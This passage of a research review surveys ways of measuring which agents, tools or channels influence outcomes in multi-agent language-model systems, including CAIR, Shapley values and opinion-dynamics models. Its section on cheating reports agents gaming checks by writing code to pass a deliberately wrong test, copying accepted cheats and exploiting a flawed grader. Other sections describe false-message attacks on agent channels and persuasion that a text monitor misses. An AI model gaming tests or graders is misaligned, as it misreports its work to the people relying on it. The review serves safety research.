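In orchestrator workflows, the hard part is finding the most influential agent after the orchestrator. Centrality probably fails at this because all the other agents tie, as they do in the invoice pipeline. In chains, CAIR usually found the right pair but often put them in the wrong order. It reproduced the full reference ranking in 29% of cases, compared with 9% for eigenvector centrality and 6% for betweenness.

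### Problems with the reference ranking

All these percentages measure agreement with a statistical model of the workflow, and that model can be wrong about influence. It learned from runs in which nobody changed an agent's output, so it can credit an agent whose output varies with the result without affecting it. It can also miss the influence of an agent that always does the same thing. For example, if one agent adds an identical safety warning to every answer, SHAP would give it almost no credit because its contribution never varies, even though replacing the warning would change every final output.

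Giloni and colleagues asked two researchers on their team, who had not worked directly on CAIR or AAW-Zoo, to judge the 70% of cases where CAIR and the reference disagreed. They preferred CAIR's ranking in 58% of these cases overall, but in only 48% for router workflows. They judged which agents seemed important from descriptions of the workflow, so their preferences are weak evidence about which agents changed the output.

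OpenAI's o1 model created the workflows through a chain of calls, designing the agents and writing their code. Language models also wrote the test queries. Giloni and colleagues describe the workflows as simple systems for research, and the chain and orchestrator workflows share the same ten goals. The results may not carry over to commercial systems with long histories, shared files and unreliable tools.

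Another test used a published tutorial workflow with a research team, a writing team and a supervisor above both. When the query asked for web research and no document, CAIR ranked only the top supervisor and the research team. Both centrality measures still placed the writing team's supervisor in the top two ranks, although it had no work to do for that query. Measuring each query separately is an advantage here. But the test had only three queries, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own expectations because they could not apply the reference method. CAIR also ranked the document-writing agent last, behind the note-taking agent, for a query that asked for a short document.

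### How the correction favours late agents

CAIR's correction for the size of the rewrite depends on the agent's position. In a run of four activations with a final change of 0.6 and a replacement change of 0.4, the output change would be:

| Activation replaced | Factor | Output change |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4/4 | 0.2 |
| Second | 3/4 | 0.3 |
| Third | 2/4 | 0.4 |
| Fourth | 1/4 | 0.5 |

The measured effects are identical, but the last agent scores two and a half times as high as the first. Giloni and colleagues justify this correction factor by noting that an early rewrite passes through more of the workflow. But the factor also lowers the score of an early error that spreads through the whole workflow, which is the kind of error a safety team would want to find.

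In chains, the reference ranking also tends to place late agents higher, so the correction could improve agreement with the reference without measuring influence any better. Giloni and colleagues found that their full formula agreed with the reference more closely than versions with parts removed, but the closer agreement could come from both rankings placing late agents higher. They did not include a ranking that simply puts the last agent first, which would have been a useful comparison.

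Another way to correct for the size of a change is to divide by it, which gives 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 at every position in the example. *IF-MAP* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this to find the agent most worth improving. It tries up to ten alternative prompts for each agent, running the whole workflow with each one, and divides the change in the task score by the distance between the embeddings of the old and new prompts. A regression combines the results into one score per agent, accounting for the direction of each change as well as its size.

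Mao and colleagues then checked the ranking by improving agents in six workflows for coding, mathematics and question answering. Optimising the prompt of the top-ranked agent raised performance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for a randomly chosen agent. Giving the top-ranked agent a stronger model raised performance by 7.6 to 16.4 points, depending on the model, compared with 3.8 to 8.6 for a random agent. Choosing agents by a simpler score, the average size of the effects without the division or the regression, produced almost the same gain from prompt optimisation (3.6 points) but a smaller gain from model upgrades (9.1 points against 12.4, averaged over five models).

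These gains are stronger evidence than agreement with a proxy, but they measure something different from what CAIR measures. Lu and colleagues found that an agent's importance depends on whether the analyst removes it, changes its model or improves its prompt. A developer looking for where a wrong output would do the most damage should therefore test the effects of wrong outputs.

### Placing guardrails by influence

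A guardrail is a check on a model's output. Giloni and colleagues used 11 guardrails, each a separate call to a language model that looks for one kind of toxic content, such as harassment or dangerous instructions. If any of them finds a problem, another model rewrites the text, with up to three rounds of correction. Checking every agent's output this way is slow, so they tried checking only the half of the agents that CAIR ranked highest.

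Across nine workflows, this cut the running time by 27.7% compared with checking every agent, and reduced the rate of non-toxic final outputs by 4.8%. The averages conceal large differences between designs:

| Design | Reduction in running time | Change in non-toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 25.5% | +1.1% |
| Orchestrator | 17.9% | −13.2% |
| Router | 39.8% | −2.2% |

Checking fewer agents substantially reduced protection in orchestrator workflows. The small improvement in chains is probably noise, since fewer checks should not make the output safer.

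Choosing the agents by the reference ranking saved about as much time (26.5%) but reduced non-toxic outputs by 11.1%. This drop is a reason to question the ranking, which the main comparison treats as correct. Giloni and colleagues did not try checking a random half of the agents, the half with the highest centrality, or only the agent that writes the final output. The test therefore shows that checking fewer agents saves time, but not how much of the remaining protection is due to CAIR.

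Other researchers choose which agents to check from the network's shape alone. *MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds up three centrality scores for each agent (number of connections, betweenness and closeness to the other agents) and audits the top 30%. The full defence recovered 92.5% of the accuracy lost to attacks, but it also includes two stages of auditing by other models, so this figure does not measure the value of centrality alone. An agent's position clearly matters in some systems. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), for example, targeting the best-connected agents was the most efficient way to attack a population that was settling on a shared convention.

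Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, provide the controls that are missing from CAIR's guardrail test. They rank the channels between agents and check the ranking against real changes in the outcome. In a simulated customer-service system, they replaced the messages on one channel with plausible but false information and counted an attack as successful if a correct decision became wrong. This table shows the share of successful attacks that entered through the highest-ranked channels:

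| Ranking | Top 10% of channels | Top 20% of channels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| Network shape only | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| MESA | 33.9% | 42.9% |

The network's shape was barely more useful than chance. MESA also removes each channel, or replaces its messages with empty filler, on ordinary tasks and measures how much accuracy falls. These two interventions account for most of its advantage. Li and colleagues also count a channel as less risky when the agents at its ends have many connections, because the receiver can compare messages from several sources. *MAS-Shield* treats many connections as a reason to audit an agent, so the two approaches count the number of connections, one of the simplest centrality measures, in opposite directions.

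Li and colleagues then added a detector that tests whether a message's claims fit the receiver's other evidence:

| Channels checked | Attacks prevented | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen at random | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| 20%, chosen by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Checking a fifth of the channels therefore gave almost the same protection as checking all of them, with fewer false alarms. But the detector missed about two thirds of the attacks even when it covered every channel, so better placement can't catch those.

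Attackers can also work around a fixed placement if they know it. Li and colleagues let an attacker corrupt three channels while the defender protected two. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time when the attacker knew the ranking but not which channels were protected, and 58% of the time when the attacker also knew the protected channels and avoided them. Drawing the two protected channels at random from the top four before each run lowered the better-informed attacker's success rate to 48% but raised the less informed attacker's to 13%.

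Ranking helps less when several agents hold the same information, because the effect of a false message then depends less on where it enters the workflow. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, warns that protecting one agent is not enough if an attacker can cause the same effect another way.

### What the offline analysis costs

Suppose a normal run has J activations. After replacing activation number j, CAIR has to run about J − j later activations again. Adding these up for every j gives J(J − 1)/2. CAIR also makes J calls to write the replacements, so the total is

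J(J − 1)/2 + J = J(J + 1)/2

A run with four activations needs 10 activations, and one with 70 needs 2,485. Giloni and colleagues don't count the original run, which adds another J activations. Including it raises the total from 10 to 14 for the short run but makes little difference to the long one. The reference method needs 150 full runs per function, or 600 activations for the short workflow.

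The slowest analysis they observed had 13 activations and took 1,466 seconds, or about 16 seconds for each of the 91 activations in the formula. At that rate, they estimate, 15 queries with 70 activations each would take about a week. The replays don't depend on each other, so running them in parallel would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the number of model calls.

The estimate assumes one replay per replacement, so CAIR's formula counts ordinary variation between runs as part of the agent's influence. Replaying each replacement ten times would increase the computation time from a week to almost ten weeks, so in a long workflow it makes sense to repeat replays only for the few agents that score highest in a first pass.

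## Networks of agents where position and influence differ

Network centrality did poorly at ranking agents in fixed workflows. It seems more likely to work when agents discuss a question over many rounds. In statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, the network and its weights determine how much each member influences the group's final opinion.

### The DeGroot model

Each agent holds a belief between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a supplier is honest. In every round, it replaces that belief with a weighted average of its own belief and its neighbours'. The weights never change, and each agent's weights add up to 1. Suppose A talks to B and C, who don't talk to each other:

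| Agent | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If A starts at 1 and B and C start at 0, A's belief falls to 0.80, 0.74 and 0.72 over three rounds, while B's and C's each rise to 0.50, 0.65 and 0.70. All three end up at about 0.71. Since only A started above zero, A's long-run influence is 0.71, which leaves 0.14 each for B and C.

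The same result follows without simulating any rounds. An agent's influence is the sum of its listeners' influence, each multiplied by the weight that the listener gives it. An agent also counts as its own listener. For B this gives

influence of B = 0.1 × influence of A + 0.5 × influence of B

so B has a fifth of A's influence, and so does C. The three must add up to 1, which makes A's influence 1/1.4, or 5/7. This is eigenvector centrality calculated from the weights instead of the bare links.

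Influence depends heavily on the weights as well as the links. If each agent gave equal weight to itself and every agent it hears, A's influence would drop to 3/7, or about 0.43, with the same links. A developer can write weights into the prompts of language-model agents, but the agents may not follow them.

### Agents drift towards the model's own opinion

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested DeGroot's forecast directly in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*. They placed 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in networks, most of them random, and had them discuss subjects such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The prompts told each agent to give its own opinion a weight of 60% or 80% and to divide the rest equally among its neighbours. Another model scored every message on a scale from "against" to "for".

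Across 315 runs the agents usually came to agree, as the DeGroot model predicts, but on a different opinion from the one it predicts. When final opinions were sorted into for, neutral and against, its forecast was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Groups that started mostly in favour of bitcoin could end up against it, while groups discussing veganism drifted towards supporting it. Yazici and colleagues suspect that the language model acquired these leanings in training.

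The network did predict how fast the agents agreed. In theory, disagreement halves every ln 2 / (−ln λ) rounds, where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. In the example with A, B and C, λ is 0.5, so disagreement halves every round or faster. The measured halving times closely matched the formula. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in groups of seven agents checking news claims. GPT-4o agents that simply read their neighbours' answers took 6.9 rounds to agree when each had two neighbours and 5.0 rounds when each had six.

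Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, estimated how strong the pull of the model's own opinion is. They fitted this equation to discussions among 30 agents:

next opinion = a × own opinion + n × neighbours' average + s × starting opinion + d × default opinion

The four weights add up to 1, and the default opinion is the same for every agent that uses the same model on the same topic. Including the default opinion reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. Across three model families and three topics, d was between 0.17 and 0.37, while s never exceeded 0.04. The neighbours' weight n ranged from 0.004 for Llama 3.1 on gun control to 0.17 for Qwen 3 on vaccines.

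If s is zero, the weight of the agents' starting opinions shrinks by a factor of 1 − d at each step. With d at 0.3, only 3% of that weight remains after ten steps, regardless of where in the network the opinions started. Centrality then predicts almost nothing about the final opinion. Probine and colleagues caution that the default opinion may also reflect the prompts and the way they scored messages.

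Agents can behave more like DeGroot's when the model has no prior opinion on the topic. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents discussed what kind of person "Noah" is, a question about nobody in particular. Five copies of DeepSeek V3 followed the averaging rule almost exactly, but the error for Mistral Large was over 100 times larger. This was an easier test than Yazici and colleagues' because He, Zhang and colleagues estimated the weights from the discussion afterwards and did not have to forecast its result. In a group of five different models, the estimated weights were very uneven, with DeepSeek V3 giving 0.76 of its weight to Qwen2.5 and none to itself. That estimate comes from one set of starting opinions, and others might give different weights.

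### Exposure and realised influence

An agent's exposure is the set of messages it could take into account. Its realised influences are the weights that those messages actually have in its next belief. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, separate the two because an agent with limited attention may use only part of what it could see. They give each source a score, which is the agent's exposure to that source multiplied by the source's centrality, and turn the scores into weights:

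weight of a source = score^(1/β) / sum of score^(1/β) over all sources

The setting β is the width of attention. For an agent with three sources that score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the formula gives these weights:

| Width β | First source | Second source | Third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Narrow attention makes a large group behave like a small one. The effective number of independent opinions is 1 divided by the sum of the squared influences. For A, B and C, it is 1/(0.71² + 0.14² + 0.14²), or about 1.8. Liu and colleagues prove that if attention is narrow enough and one source dominates for all the other agents, this number stays at 8 or below no matter how many agents join.

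The researchers then ran 24 agents on puzzles in which each agent held a different clue, with a confident but wrong agent at the centre. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. It raised accuracy by 61 points in Werewolf, a game in which 16 players try to identify a hidden enemy. Removing the wrong source eliminated the collapse at narrow widths, and lowering the weight of any source getting more than its share of attention largely eliminated it.

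These experiments show what happens when influence is concentrated, but not how concentrated it normally is. The researchers chose β and applied it by showing each agent only the sources that made up 90% of its weight. At β = 0.1, the agent in the table would see one source out of three. The "realised influence" is therefore a formula based on position that the software enforces, and they did not measure which of the visible messages the model used. In a separate check where agents estimated a number, the formula's predictions explained 74% of the variation in the groups' estimates, which is moderate support for it.

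### Larger models have more influence from the same position

*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which every agent has the same position, so any centrality score would produce a tie. In it, 24 agents play a naming game, with eight each running on a large, a medium and a small model from the same family. Each agent remembers the last 20 labels it heard. At the start, its memory contains only its own model's label, a meaningless string such as "fmhja". In each step, a randomly chosen speaker says one label and a randomly chosen listener adds it to its memory, dropping the oldest. The game ends when the group settles on a label or after 1,440 steps.

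The most capable model's label won most often in all seven families tested, with 108 games per family. In the Gemma 4 family, it won 78% of games, against 33% expected by chance. When only two models competed, the larger one won 67% to 83% of games, depending on the family. In a control with three models of about the same size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of games, too close to chance to name a winner.

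Minegishi and colleagues' explanation is that larger models exaggerate the majority in their memory. If 12 of the 20 remembered labels are the same, an agent that copied one at random would output that label 60% of the time, and a larger model outputs it more often. It therefore keeps repeating its own label while smaller models start to switch. An orchestrator that runs on a stronger model than its subagents may therefore have extra influence beyond what its central position gives it. The labels had no right answer, though, and the advantage could be smaller when agents have evidence to discuss.

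### Changes of belief that don't appear in the messages

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulated discussions that suggest an analyst would miss a lot of the influence between agents by looking for it in what they write. The networks came from Twitter and had 18 to 42 accounts. In each discussion, one agent argued for a policy, or two agents argued for opposite sides, over ten rounds. After each round, the software gave every other agent a multiple-choice question about the policy and calculated that agent's stance from the probabilities of the seven answers.

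With a single persuader, 53% of the GPT-4o agents ended up on the persuader's side after moving at least a tenth of the scale in that direction. Yet across the experiment, agents said they had reversed their opinion in only 0.2% of messages and softened it in 12%. A monitor that reads only the text would see agents hedging and repeating the persuader's style of argument, but little sign that their answers had changed.

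The software also logged which agents had seen which posts. When two persuaders competed, each direct exposure was associated with a shift of 0.0025 to 0.0069 towards that persuader, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over about 50 exposures, that adds up to between an eighth and a third of the scale. Exposure to posts that other agents passed on usually had a smaller association, or none that the study could detect. With only one persuader, the number of exposures hardly predicted anything.

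These are associations, since the researchers didn't randomly assign who saw each post. They also set each agent's starting stance according to its position in the network, so the effects of stance and position are hard to separate. Even so, the results suggest caution about simple rules for network shape. A lone persuader moved fewer agents in the densest network than in the sparser ones (22–52% versus 69–83%), but when there was an opponent, the first persuader moved more agents in the densest network than in the sparser ones (49–68% versus 37–55%).

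### The same network can spread one post and stop another

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied networks of 1,000 agents that decide whether to share a political post. Each agent, running on a small Mistral model, sees only the post, the number of accounts it follows and how many of them have shared it. The researchers measured a single agent's response by asking the model the same question 200 times for each combination of these two numbers.

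When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, which is the same fraction, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared, the agents shared a post about gun rights 82% of the time and the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

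To predict a whole cascade, the researchers calculated the chance that an agent has shared by the time m of its k contacts have done so:

1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

Here f(m, k) is the measured chance of sharing when m of k contacts have shared. If the chance is 0.2 after the first contact shares and 0.5 after the second, the total chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Standard cascade equations using these chances closely reproduced the full simulations. When the researchers averaged the responses over agents with different numbers of contacts, the predicted reach was off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points in the networks with the most unequal numbers of contacts.

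No correction based on the network alone could fix this, because two posts could produce errors of different sizes, or even in opposite directions, on the same network. The agents had no memory and saw only the measured quantities, which makes the close match between the full prediction and the simulations less surprising. Measuring every combination for agents with up to 155 contacts also takes more than two million short queries per post, although the results then apply to any network within that range.

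### Measuring how cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of one agent's effect on another, from 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to write code to suit the tests and to report a task they could not complete. Before submitting, an agent could open a record of its teammates' code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected.

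Vaid changed only what was in the record and compared how often the agents cheated. Each percentage here comes from 78 agents:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

A single entry therefore raised the probability of cheating by 41 to 77 percentage points, depending on which agent read it. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't cheat in any of the 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Even with the code unchanged, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

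In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated anyway. So even when a detector catches nearly everything, a harmful message can have considerable influence if other agents can still read it. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected code would help.

Vaid tested how far cheating would spread by planting one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Nothing was labelled "accepted". On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the overall share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating did not spread through the network on every task.

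An outbreak is hard to interpret without a comparison like Vaid's. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems. They had solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. The log shows which agent found the flaw first, but some of the others might have found it on their own. In Vaid's teams, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. They had read that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

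### Choosing what to test

The network is still useful for planning these measurements because it shows which agents a message could reach, directly or through others, and how quickly a group is likely to agree. A developer can use centrality to decide which agents to test first, since a false message from a well-connected agent has more readers. Measuring how those readers respond requires an experiment that gives the same agent different messages and compares its responses. The messages should vary in content and in whether a label marks them as accepted, and the test should include every model in the system and realistic numbers of contacts.

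This doesn't require testing every link. Each of Vaid's networks had 256 × 6 = 1,536 links, and testing them all with and without a cheat, 84 times in each condition, would take about 258,000 runs. Agents with the same model, prompt and number of contacts can share one measurement, so a network with three kinds of agent and one message of concern needs 3 × 2 × 84 = 504 runs. This works only if the agents have no long histories of their own. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents began a new problem with an empty record. Those that had seen an earlier cheat be accepted went on to cheat 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the others.

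## Removing tools and agents, one at a time or in groups

Experiments that change one message or one agent at a time can miss the influence of components that substitute for each other, such as two sources that contain the same fact. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, also count what each component adds when some or all of the others are missing.

### How Shapley values divide the credit

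Imagine that an agent starts with no tools and receives them one by one. Each tool gets credit for the improvement when it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival. Suppose there are two search tools that find the same pages, and the agent scores 1 if it has at least one of them and 0 if it has neither:

| Order of arrival | Credit to tool A | Credit to tool B |
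|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Leave-one-out looks only at the last arrival, when the other tool is already there, so it gives each tool 1 − 1 = 0.

The general formula for component i is

Shapley value = sum over all groups S without i of weight × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

weight = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

Here v(S) is the system's score when only the components in group S are present, n is the total number of components, and |S| is the number in S. The exclamation mark means a factorial, such as 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The weight is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S are added before i. For tool A, S is either empty or contains only B, and both weights are 1/2. Tool A's value is therefore 1/2 × (1 − 0) + 1/2 × (1 − 1) = 0.5.

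Shapley values always add up to the difference between having all the components and having none. Leave-one-out scores can add up to less, as in the example below, or to more if a result requires several components at once. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which a correct diagnosis is worth 10 points. Agents A and B can reach it together, and C can reach it alone. Removing any one agent leaves the score at 10, so leave-one-out would give all three a zero. The Shapley values are 6.7 for C and 1.7 each for A and B, because C supplies the diagnosis in every order of adding the agents except those in which A and B both come before C.

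The more useful score depends on what the developer wants to know. Someone trying to cut costs can drop either search tool, as its leave-one-out score of zero suggests, but not both. Those two zero scores would mislead a reviewer who wants to know which tools the answers rely on. Neither type of score measures how much damage a false result from a tool would do. Measuring that requires replacing the tool's output, as CAIR does with agents' outputs.

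Documents often overlap too. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit among the sources that a search assistant retrieves. The method splits the answer into key points, asks a language model how well each source supports each point, and calculates exact Shapley values from the replies. With ten sources and five key points, this takes 50 short model calls and no re-runs. When sources overlap, the more relevant one gets more of the credit. The scores measure how well each source supports the answer, which may differ from how much it changed the answer.

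### Rerunning an agent with some of its tools

Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, applied Shapley values to an agent's tools. The method needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, so it also works with models that a company offers through an interface:

1. It runs the agent with all its tools and saves the answer.
2. It removes each tool in turn and runs the agent again.
3. It runs the agent with randomly chosen subsets of the tools.
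4. It compares each new answer with the saved one, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings as the value of that subset.
5. It estimates the Shapley values from these similarities.

The tests used GPT-4o mini and questions from API-Bank, a collection of tasks with working tools. The questions called for arithmetic, stock prices or facts from Wikipedia, and each had one tool that the agent was expected to use.

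| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Nine prompts with 3 tools, three analyses each | The expected tool always ranked first, and the scores from different analyses had a mean cosine similarity of 0.945 |
| Removing the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked tool | Similarity to the original answer fell by 0.67 or 0.05 |
| Seven prompts with 4 unrelated tools added to the original 3 | The expected tool averaged 0.53 and the unrelated tools 0.07; the expected tool ranked first for 6 of the 7 prompts |
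| Questions from all three subjects with 6 tools | The expected tool ranked first 86% of the time |

These are small, easy tests. Three tools have only eight possible subsets, so a developer could run them all without sampling. The second test largely repeats a measurement already used in the scores, since the method always tries removing each tool by itself. For a prompt such as "Calculate (5+6)*3", a developer could probably identify the right tool from the calculator call in an ordinary log. Horovicz didn't add interchangeable tools or compare the ranking with leave-one-out, so the tests don't show whether the extra runs improved the ranking.

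Similarity is also a limited measure of a tool's value. A tool that corrects an answer and a tool that spoils it can both get a high score, because removing either one changes the text. A wrong account number may barely affect the similarity, as with CAIR. Horovicz notes that the method doesn't measure how tools work together or whether the order of the calls matters.

The number of runs grows quickly. With a sampling ratio r, which sets the share of the remaining subsets to try, the method needs about

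n + r × (2ⁿ − n − 1)

runs for n tools. For 8 tools and a ratio of 0.5, that is about 130. For 20 tools it is over 500,000, which would take two months at ten seconds per run.

### Why removing a tool differs from removing a result

AgentSHAP removes a tool from the list of tools that the model can see. This eliminates every call to that tool, along with its name and description. The agent may then use another tool or answer from memory, so the rest of the run can change too.

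*When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) reports that adding an unnecessary tool can stop language models from answering questions they could otherwise answer, even when they never call it. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope recovered most of the lost answers, but made the models somewhat less likely to use the tool when they needed it. The experiments covered ten subjects with one tool each, so the effect may differ for agents with many tools. A method that starts from the log of calls would miss the influence of a tool that was never called, but removing the tool from the list of available tools would detect it.

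*Eta Given Delta* (2026) counts a tool as useful overall if having it raises the agent's expected share of correct answers. The paper tested two coding agents by removing their tools for reading logs, chat messages and issue tickets. It kept the basic tools for running commands and editing files because the agents could not finish the work without them, so removing one would have shown only that it was necessary.

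To measure the effect of one wrong vendor record in the invoice pipeline, a developer should keep the database available and replace only that record. If the database returned 500 correct records and one false one, removing the whole database would give a single score for all 501.

### Sampling orders instead of subsets

A cheaper way to estimate Shapley values is to pick some random orders of arrival and average the credit over those. Each order takes one run per component, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of components. These are the approximate numbers of runs:

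| Components | Leave-one-out | AgentSHAP at a ratio of 0.5 | 100 random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 130 | 800 |
| 12 | 13 | 2,050 | 1,200 |
| 20 | 21 | 524,000 | 2,000 |

In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) used random orders to explain inflation shocks, market turmoil and political polarisation in simulations. They ranked individual actions, such as one agent's decision to sell shares on one day. In a test with 20 actions, they could also compute the exact values. The cosine similarity between the estimated and exact values was 0.66 to 0.98 with 10 orders, at least 0.95 with 100, and at least 0.99 with 1,000.

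Tang and colleagues replaced actions with safe ones chosen by experts, because deleting an action could leave a gap in the simulation. In the stock market, for example, the safe action was to hold. With GPT-4o mini agents in that market, replacing the three highest-ranked actions lowered the final risk by 38%, and replacing the top ten lowered it by 60%. Replacing ten random actions lowered it by about 1%, and two methods that asked a language model to score the actions lowered it by at most 5%.

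Replacing the top-ranked actions didn't always lower the risk. In a simulated economy with Qwen-Plus agents, replacing the top three raised it by 32%. A Shapley value averages an action's effect over many groups of actions, so it doesn't guarantee what will happen when an analyst changes a few actions in the actual run.

An average run of the simulated economy had 338 actions, so 1,000 orders required 338,000 simulations. This was feasible because the simulations used only recorded actions and safe substitutes, so the agents' language models made no new decisions. The scores therefore leave out how other agents would have reacted to the change. An office pipeline in which later agents must respond to new information would need new model calls for each simulation.

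In the economy, risk often built up long before the event. Depending on the model, actions in the first 21% to 54% of the run contributed, on average, 90% of the risk that counted as extreme. The measured risk was still below the threshold at that point, so an alarm set to the threshold would not have gone off. The attribution can't give early warning either, because it works backwards from the final risk.

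### Three choices behind a ranking of agents

To rank whole agents, an analyst has to choose an intervention (such as removing an agent or changing its model), the groups of agents to change together, and a metric (such as the share of tasks completed or the number of tokens used). Lu and colleagues varied all three to find out how much each affects the ranking.

Most of their experiments used GPT-5.4 agents on four sets of tasks: crafting items in a Minecraft-like world (PlanCraft), office work (WorkBench), research questions (BrowseComp-Plus) and programming (LiveCodeBench). Each team had four or five workers, who worked separately, shared findings with each other, reported to an orchestrator, or both shared findings and reported. The researchers ranked the agents on 100 tasks from each set and used 200 others to test the effects of changing agents.

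An agent's measured effect depended heavily on the intervention. In the programming teams, only one agent could write code. In teams without an orchestrator, removing that agent had a Shapley value of −0.62 or −0.64, on a scale where 1 is complete success, while giving it a better prompt added only 0.02 to 0.03. Removing an orchestrator reduced success by 0.16 to 0.34, but running it on a different model usually changed little. An agent can therefore be essential to a team even if changing it does little to improve results.

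*HiveMind* (2025) ranks agents by Shapley values, calculated by removing agents, to decide whose prompt to improve. When Lu and colleagues improved one agent's prompt per team, choosing the agent by this ranking led to an average success rate of 44.2%. Choosing the agent by testing the improved prompts one at a time led to 48.0%, and producing the ranking this way used 12% fewer tokens.

Removing agents can identify those that a team would be better off without. On WorkBench, the most helpful single removal raised success by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%. On the harder research questions, however, success fell as soon as the first agent was removed.

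### When removing one agent at a time is enough

Lu and colleagues compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Leave-one-out and Shapley rankings had an average correlation of 0.82 for removal and about 0.65 for changes of model. When the researchers changed agents in the order of each ranking, the average success rate was only 0.4 percentage points lower with the leave-one-out order than with the Shapley order. The typical success rate was 38%.

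Leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. These are the costs of removing agents from all four kinds of team:

| Tasks | One agent at a time | Every possible group | Saving in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench | $44 | $145 | 3.3 times |
| PlanCraft | $213 | $705 | 3.3 times |
| LiveCodeBench | $625 | $1,354 | 2.2 times |
| BrowseComp-Plus | $1,857 | $4,165 | 2.2 times |

The savings are modest here because a team missing most of its agents uses few tokens. When the researchers changed agents' models instead of removing them, every agent still had to run, and leave-one-out used 5.3 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. The gap would widen quickly in larger teams, since each additional agent doubles the number of groups.

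Redundancy among agents weakened the match between leave-one-out scores and Shapley values. In the WorkBench teams, two agents had identical roles handling customer records and email. Without an orchestrator, the correlation between the two measures fell to 0.50 when the agents worked separately and 0.10 when they shared findings. The full team could do without most of its members, so leave-one-out gave most of them scores near zero, while Shapley values also counted how useful they were in smaller groups.

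Part of the agreement elsewhere came from one obviously essential agent, such as the orchestrator or the only agent able to write code, which any reasonable method will rank first. When Lu and colleagues kept that agent in every group and ranked only the others, the correlation fell by 0.11 on average. Leave-one-out is therefore reliable for finding an agent that a team can't do without, but less reliable for ranking the rest.

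Jiang and colleagues found weaker agreement in teams whose agents each answered part of a health question. Kendall's correlation, which tends to be lower than Spearman's for the same rankings, was 0.58 for three agents and 0.44 for four. The correlation fell to zero when each agent had an identical copy.

Their alternative estimates Shapley values from a single recorded run. A language model notes which agents' statements support each point in the answer. The software turns these notes into rules such as "(A and B) or C" and calculates the values from the rules. With three agents, the correlation with the full Shapley ranking was 0.81, and the method took about 14 model calls per question instead of 96. With four agents, the correlation was 0.67. The method repeatedly credited one agent and overlooked another that had made the same point, so it can still miss redundancy.

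A high Shapley value also doesn't mean that an error in that agent would do the most damage. In another of Jiang and colleagues' workflows, the last agent only merged and formatted the others' work and scored very low, but the quality of the answers dropped sharply when the researchers deliberately disrupted it. A developer who placed safety checks only on the highest-scoring agents would leave this one unprotected.

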